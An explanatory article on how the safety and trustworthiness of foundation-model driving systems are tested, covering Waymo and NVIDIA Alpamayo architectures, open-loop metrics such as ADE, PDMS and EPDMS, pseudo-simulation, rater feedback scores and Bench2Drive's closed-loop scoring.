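# How the safety and trustworthiness of foundation-model driving systems are tested

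## Driving systems built on foundation models and what a test of one must show

An automated driving system turns sensor readings into the movement of a vehicle. Cameras record the surroundings many times a second, and some vehicles add radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software uses these readings to work out what is nearby and what it may do next. It then outputs a trajectory, which lists where the vehicle should be at specific times over the next few seconds. A controller converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. The software replaces the trajectory with a new one a fraction of a second later. Engineers call the vehicle under the system's control the ego vehicle to distinguish it from other traffic.

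In recent years, some developers have built driving software on foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data and then adapted to a particular task. They hope that a network trained on a wide range of pictures and text will cope with things that rarely appear in driving data, such as a burning car or a police officer's gesture.

### Three designs

The oldest design is a chain of separate modules. Perception finds the objects, prediction estimates where they will go, and planning picks a path. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that this design gives each module a clear objective and makes failures interpretable. Its weakness is that information gets lost between modules. If the perception module passes on only "pedestrian, 20 metres, walking", the planner cannot take into account that the pedestrian was looking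 at a phone. Errors also grow as they pass from one module to the next, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*.

An end-to-end design replaces the chain with one network that learns to turn sensor data into a trajectory, usually by imitating recorded drivers. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a small camera-only network with 68 million parameters (the numbers that training sets), which trains in under a day on a single machine with eight graphics processors. In one simulator it outscored two foundation models of about ten billion parameters each, so a larger model does not necessarily drive better. The term "end-to-end" is used loosely, and many of the networks it describes still contain maps or lists of objects. According to Guan and colleagues, they qualify because training adjusts the whole network to improve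 the final driving.

The third design builds structure around a central foundation model. Two such systems serve as examples throughout.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, outlined its architecture in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. Two components read the scene in parallel. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data and quickly produces a list of objects, together with embeddings, which are strings of numbers that carry information from one network to another. A vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes in images and text, processes the camera images more slowly. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini to handle unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the lanes may be physically clear, but the VLM can still send a signal that favours turning round. Both components feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will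 do and generates the ego vehicle's trajectory. The VLM could not drive the vehicle alone because, as Waymo writes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, such models are too slow for real-time control and have limited spatial awareness. The system also takes detailed maps as an input, alongside the sensor data.

After the decoder, a separate onboard validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law, and acts as a backstop when a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls this layer independent and cites it as the reason its system is not a black box. But Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based", so it needs tests of its own. Waymo also says the decoder produces signals for validating trajectories, so it is unclear how much of the layer's information about the road is independent of the network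 it checks.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo is a family of vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in images and text and output a driving action or path, often with a written reason. Anyone may download the weights (the values of the parameters). NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that takes in images from several cameras and a short record of the ego vehicle's recent motion. An encoder cuts each image into patches and compresses them into tokens, the units that a language model processes. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens, so four cameras with four frames each produce 2,560. A language-model backbone then writes a brief reason in a format called Chain of Causation. In the training examples, each reason contains at most one decision about speed and one about steering, and includes only evidence that was visible before the decision. Finally, a decoder called the "action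 expert" starts from random noise and refines it into a path of 64 points, one for every tenth of a second, which covers 6.4 seconds.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second when a pedestrian steps onto a crossing 30 metres ahead. The model might write that it is yielding because a pedestrian has entered the crossing. The action expert expresses its plan as pairs of acceleration and curvature, which equations of motion convert into positions. With an acceleration of −2 m/s² and no curvature, the speed after the first 0.1-second step is 10 − 0.2 = 9.8 m/s, and the car has moved 0.1 × (10 + 9.8)/2 = 0.99 metres. After fifty steps the car has stopped, having travelled 25 metres, and is 5 metres short of the crossing. This format keeps the path close to what a real car can do, but it does not force the path to agree with the sentence. If the action expert had output zero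 acceleration, the same sentence would have accompanied a path straight over the crossing. NVIDIA uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for good outputs, to make the path match the stated reason more often. It reports a 37% gain in consistency between reason and action, though mismatches can still occur.

Both companies build large "teacher" models and then distil them, which means training a smaller "student" to reproduce the teacher's outputs. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), the Alpamayo models on offer by August 2026, with 10 to 34 billion parameters, were teachers for use in data centres, not cars. The in-car version followed in November. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes a two-billion-parameter model that writes a reason only when one is needed and takes 160 to 190 milliseconds from image to trajectory.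 A car at 50 km/h travels 2.2 to 2.6 metres in that time. A benchmark score for the 34-billion-parameter teacher does not measure the performance of the smaller network that steers the car.

### Why tests of the parts no longer suffice

In a modular driving system, an engineer can specify what each part must do and test whether it does. For example, the perception module must detect pedestrians within a set distance, and the engineer can measure how often it does so using a set of labelled images. Each test has a right answer, although these tests do not prove that the car is safe.

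Foundation models weaken the method at several points, the first of which is defining the right answer. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a "specification bottleneck" in which formal verification needs properties to verify and testing needs criteria, but requirements for learned systems are rarely specified completely. No document lists everything a driving network should notice. A list that includes "vehicle" may omit "vehicle on fire", and one that includes the fire will omit something else. An embedding also has no correct value, so engineers can only judge it by the quality of the driving it produces.

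Even when a component has a clear score, that score may have little to do with driving. Guan and colleagues note that detection metrics for perception modules may relate only weakly to planning. Suppose two detectors are each tested on 10,000 pedestrians. The first misses 100, all behind a fence, and the second misses 10, all in the road at night. The second detector has the better score, but it would make the car more dangerous.

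In a modular system, a programmer can rewrite the traffic-light module without changing the tracker. A jointly trained network uses the same parameters for many purposes, so training it on police hand signals can also change how the car merges or how much room it gives a cyclist. Strictly, every earlier test result applies only to the earlier weights, so the developer has to repeat the tests or argue that the old results carry over.

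An update also goes to every car at once, whether it makes the driving better or worse. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. When a human driver misreads an officer, the mistake is limited to that driver, but here the fault was in the whole fleet, even though by Waymo's figures the fleet has far fewer serious crashes than human drivers do. Three months earlier Waymo had used an officer's hand signals as its example of what the VLM is for. A test of the VLM alone might not have caught the problem. The VLM could misread the gesture, the decoder could give too little weight to a correct reading, or the car could stop and then set off too soon.

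### The model and the vehicle around it

That example depends on the difference between testing a model and testing a system, which published results often blur. The model is the network that proposes trajectories. The system is the model together with its validation layer, maps, sensors, brakes and the remote staff who help a vehicle in difficulty. Most academic benchmarks test the model rather than the whole system that the public encounters.

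A system can be much safer than its model. Suppose a model proposes a path into a collision in 1 scene out of 10,000, and a checker stops 99% of such paths. If the checker's misses are independent of the model's errors, a dangerous path gets through in 1 scene out of a million. But suppose half of the model's errors occur because it failed to detect an object, and the checker relies on the same list of objects. The checker then misses all of that half and stops 99% of the rest. Dangerous paths get through in about 1 scene out of 19,800, so the checker only halves the risk. Testing the model and the checker separately and multiplying the results would overstate the system's safety about fifty-fold.

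A system can also be worse than its model. A checker that brakes hard for a plastic bag risks a rear-end collision, and an outdated map can mislead a network that would have driven well using only its cameras. If a trip ends well because remote staff intervened, the system succeeded, but the trip provides little evidence about the model.

The person's role in the system depends on the level of automation. The usual scale, from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from 0 to 5. At Level 0, a person does all the sustained driving. Level 1 automates steering or speed and Level 2 automates both, but in both cases the driver supervises throughout. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the complete driving task while it is engaged. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request, while at Level 4 the system must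 bring the car to safety by itself. Level 5 removes Level 4's limits on where and when the system can drive. Waymo's cars operate at Level 4, and NVIDIA offers Alpamayo as a basis for building Level 4 vehicles. The 2021 revision of the scale also added terms for remote support (SAE International, *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation*, 2021).

Levels 1 to 4 all come with an operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, weather and speeds in which the system is meant to drive. A safety claim means little without a stated domain. The domain can also change while the software stays the same. For example, shortly before the recalls, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*), which removed a whole class of road from their domain.

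Developers have long tested driving systems in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists all three, and the new United Nations regulation on automated driving calls for them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *ADS* (2026). Research on foundation models relies heavily on a fourth method, testing on recorded driving, because it is cheap and easy to repeat.

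| Place of testing | Does the scene react to the car? | What usually undergoes the test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | No | The model alone | The model never meets the results of its own errors |
| Simulation | Yes, as far as the simulator allows | The model, or the full driving software | Sensor images and road users are artificial |
| Closed track | Yes, with staged traffic | The whole vehicle | Few scenes, all of them chosen beforehand |
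| Public road | Yes | The whole vehicle and its remote staff | Dangerous events are rare and nobody can repeat them |

Waymo argues that nothing replaces miles driven without a human in the car, and that improving a Level 2 system until it can drive alone is "a false summit". The company has an interest in saying so, since it has those miles and several rivals started from driver assistance. But the argument has some force, because a supervising driver takes over before many errors play out, so testers don't see what the car would have done.

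### Safety and trustworthiness

Engineers in this field define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) traces this principle to two automotive standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faulty electronics, while SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality") covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system is not good enough for the situation. Most failures of a driving network fall under SOTIF. UN News (2026) reported that United Nations rules also require manufacturers to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk.

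The definition allows some crashes. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft regulation, describes a residual risk that must be below an unreasonable level. Setting that level requires a judgement about what society will accept, which no measurement can provide. The definition also concerns future harm, so a past record is only evidence of safety.

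Trustworthiness is broader than safety and covers the properties that give people reason to rely on a system in situations they have not yet seen it handle. One is robustness, which means that small or irrelevant changes to the input do not disrupt the driving. Another is visual grounding, which means that the system's actions depend on what is in the image and not on other cues. If the system explains its actions, the explanations should be faithful, meaning that they reflect what produced those actions. Its limits should also be predictable, so that an operator can tell beforehand where it will fail.

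A car can drive a million miles without a crash even though its driving system is not trustworthy. Suppose that about once in 100,000 miles the car meets a kind of scene in which the network plans a path by extending the car's recent motion, without using the camera images. Over a million miles, it meets about ten such scenes. Carrying on as before is usually harmless, so assume the chance of a crash is one in ten each time. The chance that the car gets through all ten without a crash is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

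The flaw adds an expected one crash per million miles, so whether the car is safe depends on how bad those crashes would be and what risk counts as reasonable. The car is not trustworthy under any definition. If the operator extends the service to a district where such scenes are ten times as common, the expected rate rises to one crash per 100,000 miles, though the weights and the clean record are the same. Such a flaw is plausible. KE:SAI lists the "copycat problem", in which a network that learns by imitation repeats the driver's previous action instead of responding to the road, as one of the two key challenges in training driving networks.

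Trustworthiness needs its own tests because no developer keeps a system's weights or domain fixed long enough for crash rates to reveal every flaw. The weights change with each release and the domain changes with each new city, so the accumulated crash record describes earlier versions of the system on other roads. If both stayed fixed, every flaw would eventually affect the crash rate. Trustworthiness would then be roughly the same as safety, and enough miles would make the separate tests redundant.

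## Scoring a planned path against recorded driving

To test a driving model on recorded driving, an engineer gives it the sensor data up to a chosen moment and collects the trajectory it plans for the next few seconds. A program then scores the trajectory. This is an open-loop test, meaning that the plan does not affect what the model sees next, because the recording of the human driver's trip is fixed. The images are real and thousands of scenes can run in parallel, but the main difficulty is deciding what makes a trajectory good.

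### Distance from the human driver

Researchers began by measuring how close the plan came to the path the human took. Let pₜ be the model's planned position at time step t, hₜ the human's position at the same step, and T the number of steps. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the two positions, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

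ADE = (1/T) × Σₜ ‖pₜ − hₜ‖

FDE = ‖p_T − h_T‖

Both are in metres, and many papers call them L2 errors. Some models output several candidate trajectories for one scene. For those, researchers often report minADE over k samples, which is the ADE of whichever candidate lies closest to the human's path:

minADEₖ = min(ADE₁, ADE₂, …, ADEₖ)

A small example shows what these numbers don't measure. The ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, and the rear of a stopped car is 27 metres ahead. The human driver brakes at 2 m/s² and stops after 25 metres. One model also brakes, but only at 1.5 m/s². Another keeps its speed and moves into an empty lane on the left.

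| Time | Human | Gentle braking | Lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 9 m ahead | 9.25 m ahead | 10 m ahead, 1 m left |
| 2 s | 16 m | 17 m | 20 m, 2.5 m left |
| 3 s | 21 m | 23.25 m | 30 m, 3.5 m left |
| 4 s | 24 m | 28 m | 40 m, 3.5 m left |
| ADE | 0 | 1.9 m | 8.0 m |
| FDE | 0 | 4.0 m | 16.4 m |

The gently braking car hits the stopped one after about 3.8 seconds, at roughly 16 km/h. The lane change is safe, but its ADE is four times that of the gentle braking because the human happened to choose the other safe option.

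A model that offered both paths would get a minADE of 1.9 metres here, and close to zero if the human had changed lanes. So minADE does not penalise a model for proposing a second reasonable path. But a car can follow only one path, and minADE does not test whether the model would pick the right one. Increasing k can also lower minADE but never raise it, and the extra paths may be nearly identical. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, drew eight trajectories per scene from a driving model and found that pairs differed by only 0.02 metres on average.

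Many scenes have a dangerous path close to the one the human drove. Zhang and colleagues also searched a library of 16,000 ready-made paths for ones that nearly matched the human driver's. In 85.8% of their training scenes, at least one path had an ADE between 0.3 and 1 metre but failed outright on a basic rule, such as avoiding collisions or staying on the road.

### The network that could not see

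The weakness became hard to ignore on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore. Although designed for perception, it became the usual benchmark for end-to-end planners. The standard scores were the L2 error over one, two and three seconds and the share of planned paths that overlapped another road user.

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, May 2023) tested a very small network with no camera or lidar input. The network received 21 numbers: the car's recent positions, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight. Its average L2 error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, one of the best camera-based planners of the time, and 1.03 for UniAD, another well-known one. The small network collided slightly more often than VAD, in 0.19% of cases against 0.14%, but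 the difference was only two or three samples out of 4,819.

The recent positions made this comparison doubtful, since they came from a human driver and a car driving itself would not have them. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) therefore removed them and kept only speed, acceleration, yaw angle and the command. The blind network's average error was still only 0.35 metres, against 0.37 for VAD and 0.46 for a version of UniAD that also received the car's own motion. Collision rates were also similar, between 0.33% and 0.37%. Every model still received a hint about the future, because the usual nuScenes command came from the recording. The command was "left" if the human driver ended up more than two metres to the left within three seconds.

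Much of the explanation is that the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of nuScenes, so extending its current motion is nearly always close to right. The cameras did help UniAD, but neither standard score measured the benefit. Li and colleagues found it by counting how often planned paths crossed the edge of the road, which happened in 2.93% of cases for the blind network and 1.59% for UniAD. Zhai and colleagues also found that the collision check used a half-metre grid so coarse that about 2% of the human drivers' own paths registered as crashes.

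Zhai and colleagues called their network "an impractical toy", and nobody concluded from it that cars can drive without seeing the road. The result showed that a nuScenes score could not distinguish a model that perceives the road from one that does not, so a better score was not evidence of better driving. *OSWAM* and *ActWorld-JEPA*, both from autumn 2026, still report displacement errors on nuScenes.

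Some researchers thought the problem was how open-loop tests were being run, not open-loop testing itself. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that these tests are useful because they are fast, and that the main issue is which test scenes and metrics to use. NAVSIM, the benchmark that most planning papers now use, changed both the scenes and the metrics.

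### Replacing distance with rules

*NAVSIM* (2024) starts from 120 hours of recorded driving and removes every scene in which a dummy planner that holds speed and heading constant does well. It also removes scenes in which the human driver scored badly, since many of those contained labelling errors. This filtering lowered the dummy planner's score from 79 to 22 out of 100 and raised the human's from 91 to 95. The standard test set, called navtest, has about 12,000 scenes.

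The scoring no longer asks where the human went. A simple simulation moves the ego vehicle along the planned path for four seconds, viewed from above, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. A program then checks what happened and computes the PDM score (PDMS), named after a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

- **NC**, no at-fault collision, is 1 if the ego vehicle causes no crash, 0 if it hits a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, and 0.5 if it hits a static object.
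- **DAC**, drivable area compliance, is 0 if the vehicle leaves the road surface and 1 otherwise.
- **TTC**, time to collision, is 0 if at any moment the vehicle would hit something within a short set time by holding its speed and heading, and 1 otherwise.
- **C**, comfort, is 1 if acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits.
- **EP**, ego progress, is the distance covered along the route as a share of what a version of the PDM planner, which knows the exact position of everything, could safely cover. It runs from 0 to 1.

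NC and DAC multiply the rest of the score, so a zero in either makes the whole score zero. In the stopped-car example, gentle braking now scores 0, while the lane change passes both checks and can score close to 1.

A plan that passes every check and makes 87.5% of the possible progress, the average for human drivers on navtest, scores (5 + 2 + 4.375)/12 = 0.95. A plan that barely moves, with an EP of 0.2 and everything else perfect, scores (5 + 2 + 1)/12 = 0.67. A plan that makes full progress but gets too close to another car, so that TTC is 0, scores (0 + 2 + 5)/12 = 0.58. A plan with an at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian scores 0, however good the rest of the plan is. Hitting a static object halves the score.

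The 0.67 is generous for a car that crawls along a fast road for no reason, since such a car endangers whoever is behind it. NAVSIM does not count a collision from behind as the ego vehicle's fault, so the crawling car would keep its 0.67 even if the following car ran into it.

Averaging can rank a planner that crashes above one that doesn't. If one planner scores 0.90 in each of 100 scenes, and another scores 0.95 in 95 scenes but hits another road user and scores zero in the other five, their averages are 0.90 and 0.9025. Judging safety therefore requires the NC column as well as the total.

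NAVSIM at least fixed the fault exposed on nuScenes, where planners could score well without camera input. On NAVSIM, a network given only the car's own motion and a driving command scored 65.6, about 18 points below the camera-based planners, which scored around 84. However, 65.6 is still a high score for a network that receives no information about the road or other traffic.

### More rules, and an excuse

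PDMS takes no account of traffic lights or of driving on the wrong side of the road. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe the second version of the benchmark, which uses an extended score:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

The new gates are driving direction compliance (DDC) and traffic light compliance (TLC). Lane keeping (LK) joins the average, and two terms replace the old comfort check. History comfort (HC) accounts for the car's recent motion. Extended comfort (EC) compares one plan with the next, so a planner loses points if its intended path keeps changing abruptly. Progress now makes up 5/16 of the average, down from 5/12, so the score of the plan that barely moves rises from 0.67 to (1 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2)/16 = 0.75.

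The extended score also ignores some of the model's penalties for breaking a rule if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. In the formula that *ActWorld-JEPA* gives, the model's sub-score becomes 1 wherever the human's was 0, for the terms that this exemption covers. Cao and colleagues added it because the labels contain errors and because breaking a rule is sometimes right. For example, when a delivery van blocks the lane, a sensible driver checks for oncoming traffic and passes the van on the wrong side of the road. Without the exemption, DDC would be 0 and the correct manoeuvre would score 0.

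A harder case is a human driver who crosses a junction just after the light has turned red, before the cross traffic moves. One model plans to stop. A second plans to cross on red, even later than the human did, and nothing in the recording hits it. The human's TLC is 0, so both models receive 1 for traffic lights. If their other terms are perfect, both score 1.0. Without the excuse, the second would have scored 0. The program checks only whether the human broke the rule, not why, so it treats the red light the same way as the delivery van. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the risk, noting that human driving is not always a gold standard for safety.

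The excuse has also made published scores hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues report that the original evaluation program applied it inconsistently when combining the sub-scores, and that version 2.2 corrects this. *OSWAM* lists an EPDMS of 90.3 on navtest for both the human driver and its own model. But the human's sub-scores in that table combine to about 94.4 under the formula, so the 90.3 probably comes from the uncorrected program. Using the corrected program, Zhang and colleagues report 97.9 for the human and 93.3 for their own model. *OSWAM*'s model therefore appears to have caught up with human drivers, while Zhang and colleagues' model is clearly behind them. Both versions of the program remain in use. *How Many Futures Are Enough?* (November 2026) uses the original so that its results can be compared with older ones.

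### Testing recovery without a full simulation

All the scores so far come from tests that start the model from a position that a human driver chose. On the road, a model that drifts half a metre to the left must plan its next move from there, which an ordinary open-loop test never requires. Cao and colleagues proposed a compromise called pseudo-simulation, which tests each planner twice per scene.

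Before testing any planner, the organisers find the point that the human driver reached after four seconds and lay out alternative positions around it. These are half a metre apart sideways, up to two metres on each side, and five metres apart along the road, within the range that hard braking or acceleration would allow. They give each position a heading and a motion history from a similar piece of human driving, and discard any position that already breaks one of the gate rules. For the rest, they produce camera images by 3D Gaussian splatting, which fits a cloud of small coloured blobs to the recorded images so that a computer can draw the scene from a new viewpoint.

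In the first stage, the planner receives the real images and plans four seconds of driving. A simulation carries out the plan, and this time a simple rule makes other vehicles respond to the ego vehicle. The program computes an EPDMS, s₁, and records where the ego vehicle ends up. In the second stage, the planner makes a new plan from each set of synthetic images, and each plan is scored separately.

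Synthetic positions close to the end of the first plan count most. A position at distance d from that end point has weight exp(−d²/2σ²), with σ² set to 0.1. The weighted average of the second-stage scores is s₂, and the final score is s₁ × s₂.

For example, suppose a first plan scores 0.9 and ends 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 metres from three synthetic positions. Before scaling, the weights are 0.82, 0.64 and 0.09, or 53%, 41% and 6% of the total. The planner scores 0.9 again from the first and third positions, but from the second it drives off the road and scores 0. The first and third positions carry 59% of the weight, so s₂ is 0.9 × 0.59 = 0.53. The final score is 0.9 × 0.53 = 0.48, compared with 0.9 in a single-stage test.

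To test whether pseudo-simulation scores predict results in a simulator where the planner's actions change the scene, Cao and colleagues ran 83 planners, 37 rule-based and 46 learned, through both pseudo-simulation and one such simulator, nuPlan. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.89. A single-stage version of the pseudo-simulation score reached 0.83, and ADE showed almost no correlation with the nuPlan results. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in nuPlan scores that a straight-line fit accounts for, so adding the second stage raised that share from about 70% to about 80%. Pseudo-simulation needed an average of 13 planner runs per scene, compared with 80 for nuPlan.

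The 0.89 correlation probably overstates how good the method is. PDMS began as a faster reimplementation of nuPlan's own scoring formula, so the two tests agree partly because they measure the same things. Cao and colleagues also chose the weighting, and decided to multiply the scores of the two stages, after seeing which options correlated best with nuPlan. Because nuPlan does not simulate cameras, the 83 planners received exact object positions instead of images, so the correlation does not show whether the synthetic images are good enough.

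A separate experiment tested whether the synthetic images themselves affect scores. A camera-based planner scored 62.3 on real first-stage images, 61.0 on synthetic copies of the same views, and 44.2 from the shifted positions. The synthetic images therefore lowered its score by about one point and the unfamiliar positions by about a further 17, which suggests that the second stage mostly measures recovery, as intended. These results do not establish a link between the scores and driving on real roads, and Cao and colleagues do not claim one. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support from a different simulator, finding that PDMS ranks eight planners in nearly the same order as the Bench2Drive benchmark does.

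Autoware, an open-source driving system, also uses EPDMS, but its version, described in *EPDMS Metrics*, omits the second stage. Cao and colleagues advise against reporting single-stage results as "NAVSIM v2" scores, because such results are not comparable with those on navhard, the official two-stage test set.

### Asking people which path is better

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) raises two objections to NAVSIM's rule-based scoring. NAVSIM needs a labelled box around an object to detect a collision with it, and annotators don't draw one around a flock of birds. It also gives zero to a car that puts two wheels on the verge to avoid a falling scooter. The paper presents Waymo's end-to-end dataset, 4,021 driving segments chosen to cover such situations, which make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving, and proposes having people judge the possible paths instead.

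A trained rater watches the segment and marks the first moment the critical event is visible. Software generates up to 64 possible paths from that point and narrows them to about a dozen varied ones. The rater picks three of these, including at least one good one, and scores each out of 10. A path loses two points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one point for unnecessary braking or poor progress. Raters can deduct more when several faults occur together.

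The rater feedback score then measures how closely the model's plan matches a well-rated path. Around each rated path there is a trust region, a rectangle that moves along with it. At city speeds of 11 m/s or more, it extends 4 metres forwards and backwards and 1 metre to each side at three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at five seconds. It shrinks to half that size at walking pace. A plan inside the rectangle receives the path's full mark, s. Outside it, the mark falls steeply:

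score = s × 0.1^(r − 1)

Here r is the plan's distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance, measured in whichever direction gives the larger ratio. A plan that is 1.2 metres to the side of a path rated 10, where 1 metre is allowed, scores 10 × 0.1^0.2 = 6.3. The program takes the best result over the three rated paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

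The rater feedback score fixes the main defect of ADE because it can reward more than one good path. In the example of the stopped car, a rater could give 10 to braking and 9 to the lane change, and a model that chose either would score high. Among 19 entries in Waymo's 2025 challenge, Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between ADE and the rater feedback score. One entry had one of the best ADEs but a rater feedback score near the bottom.

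But the score no longer includes a collision check. The plan that brakes too gently and hits the stopped car is 2.25 metres ahead of the human's path at three seconds and would be 6.25 metres ahead at five. Both distances are within the limits at 10 m/s, which are 3.8 and 6.8 metres. If the raters gave the human's path 10, this plan also gets 10.

The rater feedback score has a floor of 4, so a harmless manoeuvre that no rater selected gets the same score as a turn into oncoming traffic. The score is therefore a better measure of whether a model has chosen a sensible manoeuvre than of whether it carries the manoeuvre out safely. PDMS has roughly the opposite strengths, at least when every object is labelled.

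### Where the scores stand

| Test | Leading result | Point of comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDMS, navtest | 93.5 | Human driver, 94.8 | Wang and colleagues; *NAVSIM* |
| EPDMS, navtest, corrected program | 93.3 | Human driver, 97.9 | Zhang and colleagues |
| EPDMS, navhard, two stages | 55.5 | Rule-based planner with exact object positions, 56.6 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Rater feedback score, 2025 challenge | 7.99 | Range of 4 to 10 | Xu and colleagues |

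Planners have little room left to improve on navtest. All eight that Wang and colleagues compared score at least 99.9 on comfort, so that term no longer separates them. Their NC scores are nearly as high, between 97.8 and 99.5. Progress scores still vary, from 78.7 to 91.3.

A planner can have a nearly perfect sub-score and still cause many of the collisions that a safety test is meant to detect. The planner that scored 93.5 has an NC of 98.6, which over 12,000 scenes means at least roughly 170 at-fault collisions in about 13 hours of driving. This count doesn't show how often the planner would crash in ordinary driving, because the scenes are deliberately difficult and the other traffic cannot get out of the way.

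Planners have much more room to improve on the two-stage test, navhard. Traffic light compliance is also near its ceiling there, at 98 or above for almost every planner, but the model from Zhang and colleagues scores only 40.4 overall, compared with 93.3 on navtest. It leaves the road in 22% of the synthetic second-stage scenes, and its lane-keeping score in them is 48.4. The system that scores 55.5 in the table uses a separate network to choose among candidate paths. The test has no human score for comparison, because nobody drove from the synthetic positions.

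Rater feedback scores have barely changed. *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (May 2026) reports 7.96 on the public validation scenes, where the previous best was 7.91. On the hidden test scenes it reports 7.74, which is below the 2025 leader's score.

The last few points on navtest may not reflect better driving. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) tested two planners that receive the exact position of every object instead of camera input, and they scored only 87.9 and 87.5 on PDMS. Camera-based planners now score five points more with less information. Part of that lead may come from a closer fit to the scoring formula, since some developers train their models directly on PDMS or EPDMS, as Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*.

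## Letting the model drive in a simulator

In a closed-loop test, the model drives the ego vehicle in a simulator. The simulator produces sensor readings, the model plans a trajectory, and a controller carries out the first part of it. The simulator then moves the vehicle and produces new readings from its new position, and the cycle repeats until the route ends. The model's plans therefore affect its later sensor readings, as they would on a real road.

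This matters because small errors can grow. Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide is in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, with 0.8 metres on each side. In the first second the model steers slightly wrong, and the car drifts 0.1 metres left. The next camera image is taken from there, so the lane markings appear a little further to the right. The model has seen few such images because it learned from recordings of human drivers, who mostly stay near the centre. If it misreads them, and each second the car drifts another 0.1 metres plus half of its current offset, the offset grows from 0.1 to 0.25, 0.48 and 0.81 metres, and the car crosses the line in the fourth second.

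Suppose another model makes the same 0.1-metre error every second but also corrects half of its current offset. Its offset goes from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.175 metres and never exceeds 0.2. An open-loop test starts every plan from the human driver's position, so it measures the same 0.1-metre error for both models.

### Feedback, reaction and realism

In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle's movement changes its later input. People often use the term as if it meant "realistic", but other road users in a closed-loop test may not react to the ego vehicle, and the images may not look like those from a real camera. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), who built the Bench2Drive benchmark, describe a choice between data that look real but do not react and simulators that react but look like cartoons. AlpaSim, a newer simulator from NVIDIA, is meant to avoid that choice by rebuilding scenes from real drives.

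| Test | Feedback to the ego vehicle | Other road users | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, original version | None, one plan per scene | Repeat their recorded movements | Real |
| Bench2Drive | Yes | Follow rules and scripts | Computer graphics |
| AlpaSim | Yes | Repeat recordings or follow a learned traffic model | Reconstructed from real drives |

When the simulator updates the scene as the ego vehicle moves but other vehicles only replay their recorded movements, it can make the ego vehicle's driving look more dangerous or safer than it is. If the ego vehicle pulls out in front of a recorded van, the van may hit it, although a real driver would have braked. A reckless lane change can also look safe because the recorded van happens to leave enough room, when a real driver might have swerved into someone else.

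### How Bench2Drive scores a drive

Bench2Drive runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It has 220 routes, each about 150 metres long, covering 44 types of scenario with an average of five routes per type. Each route contains one difficult event, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car or an oncoming vehicle cutting across the ego vehicle's lane. The routes also fall into five groups by the ability they test: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs.

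The main result is the Driving Score. For route i, let RCᵢ be the percentage of the route that the car completes, and let pᵢ₁, pᵢ₂ and so on be the penalty factors for its infractions. Over n routes,

Driving Score = (1/n) × Σ (RCᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …)

Hitting a pedestrian has a factor of 0.50, hitting a vehicle 0.60 and running a red light 0.70. The success rate is simpler:

Success rate = routes completed without an infraction / all routes

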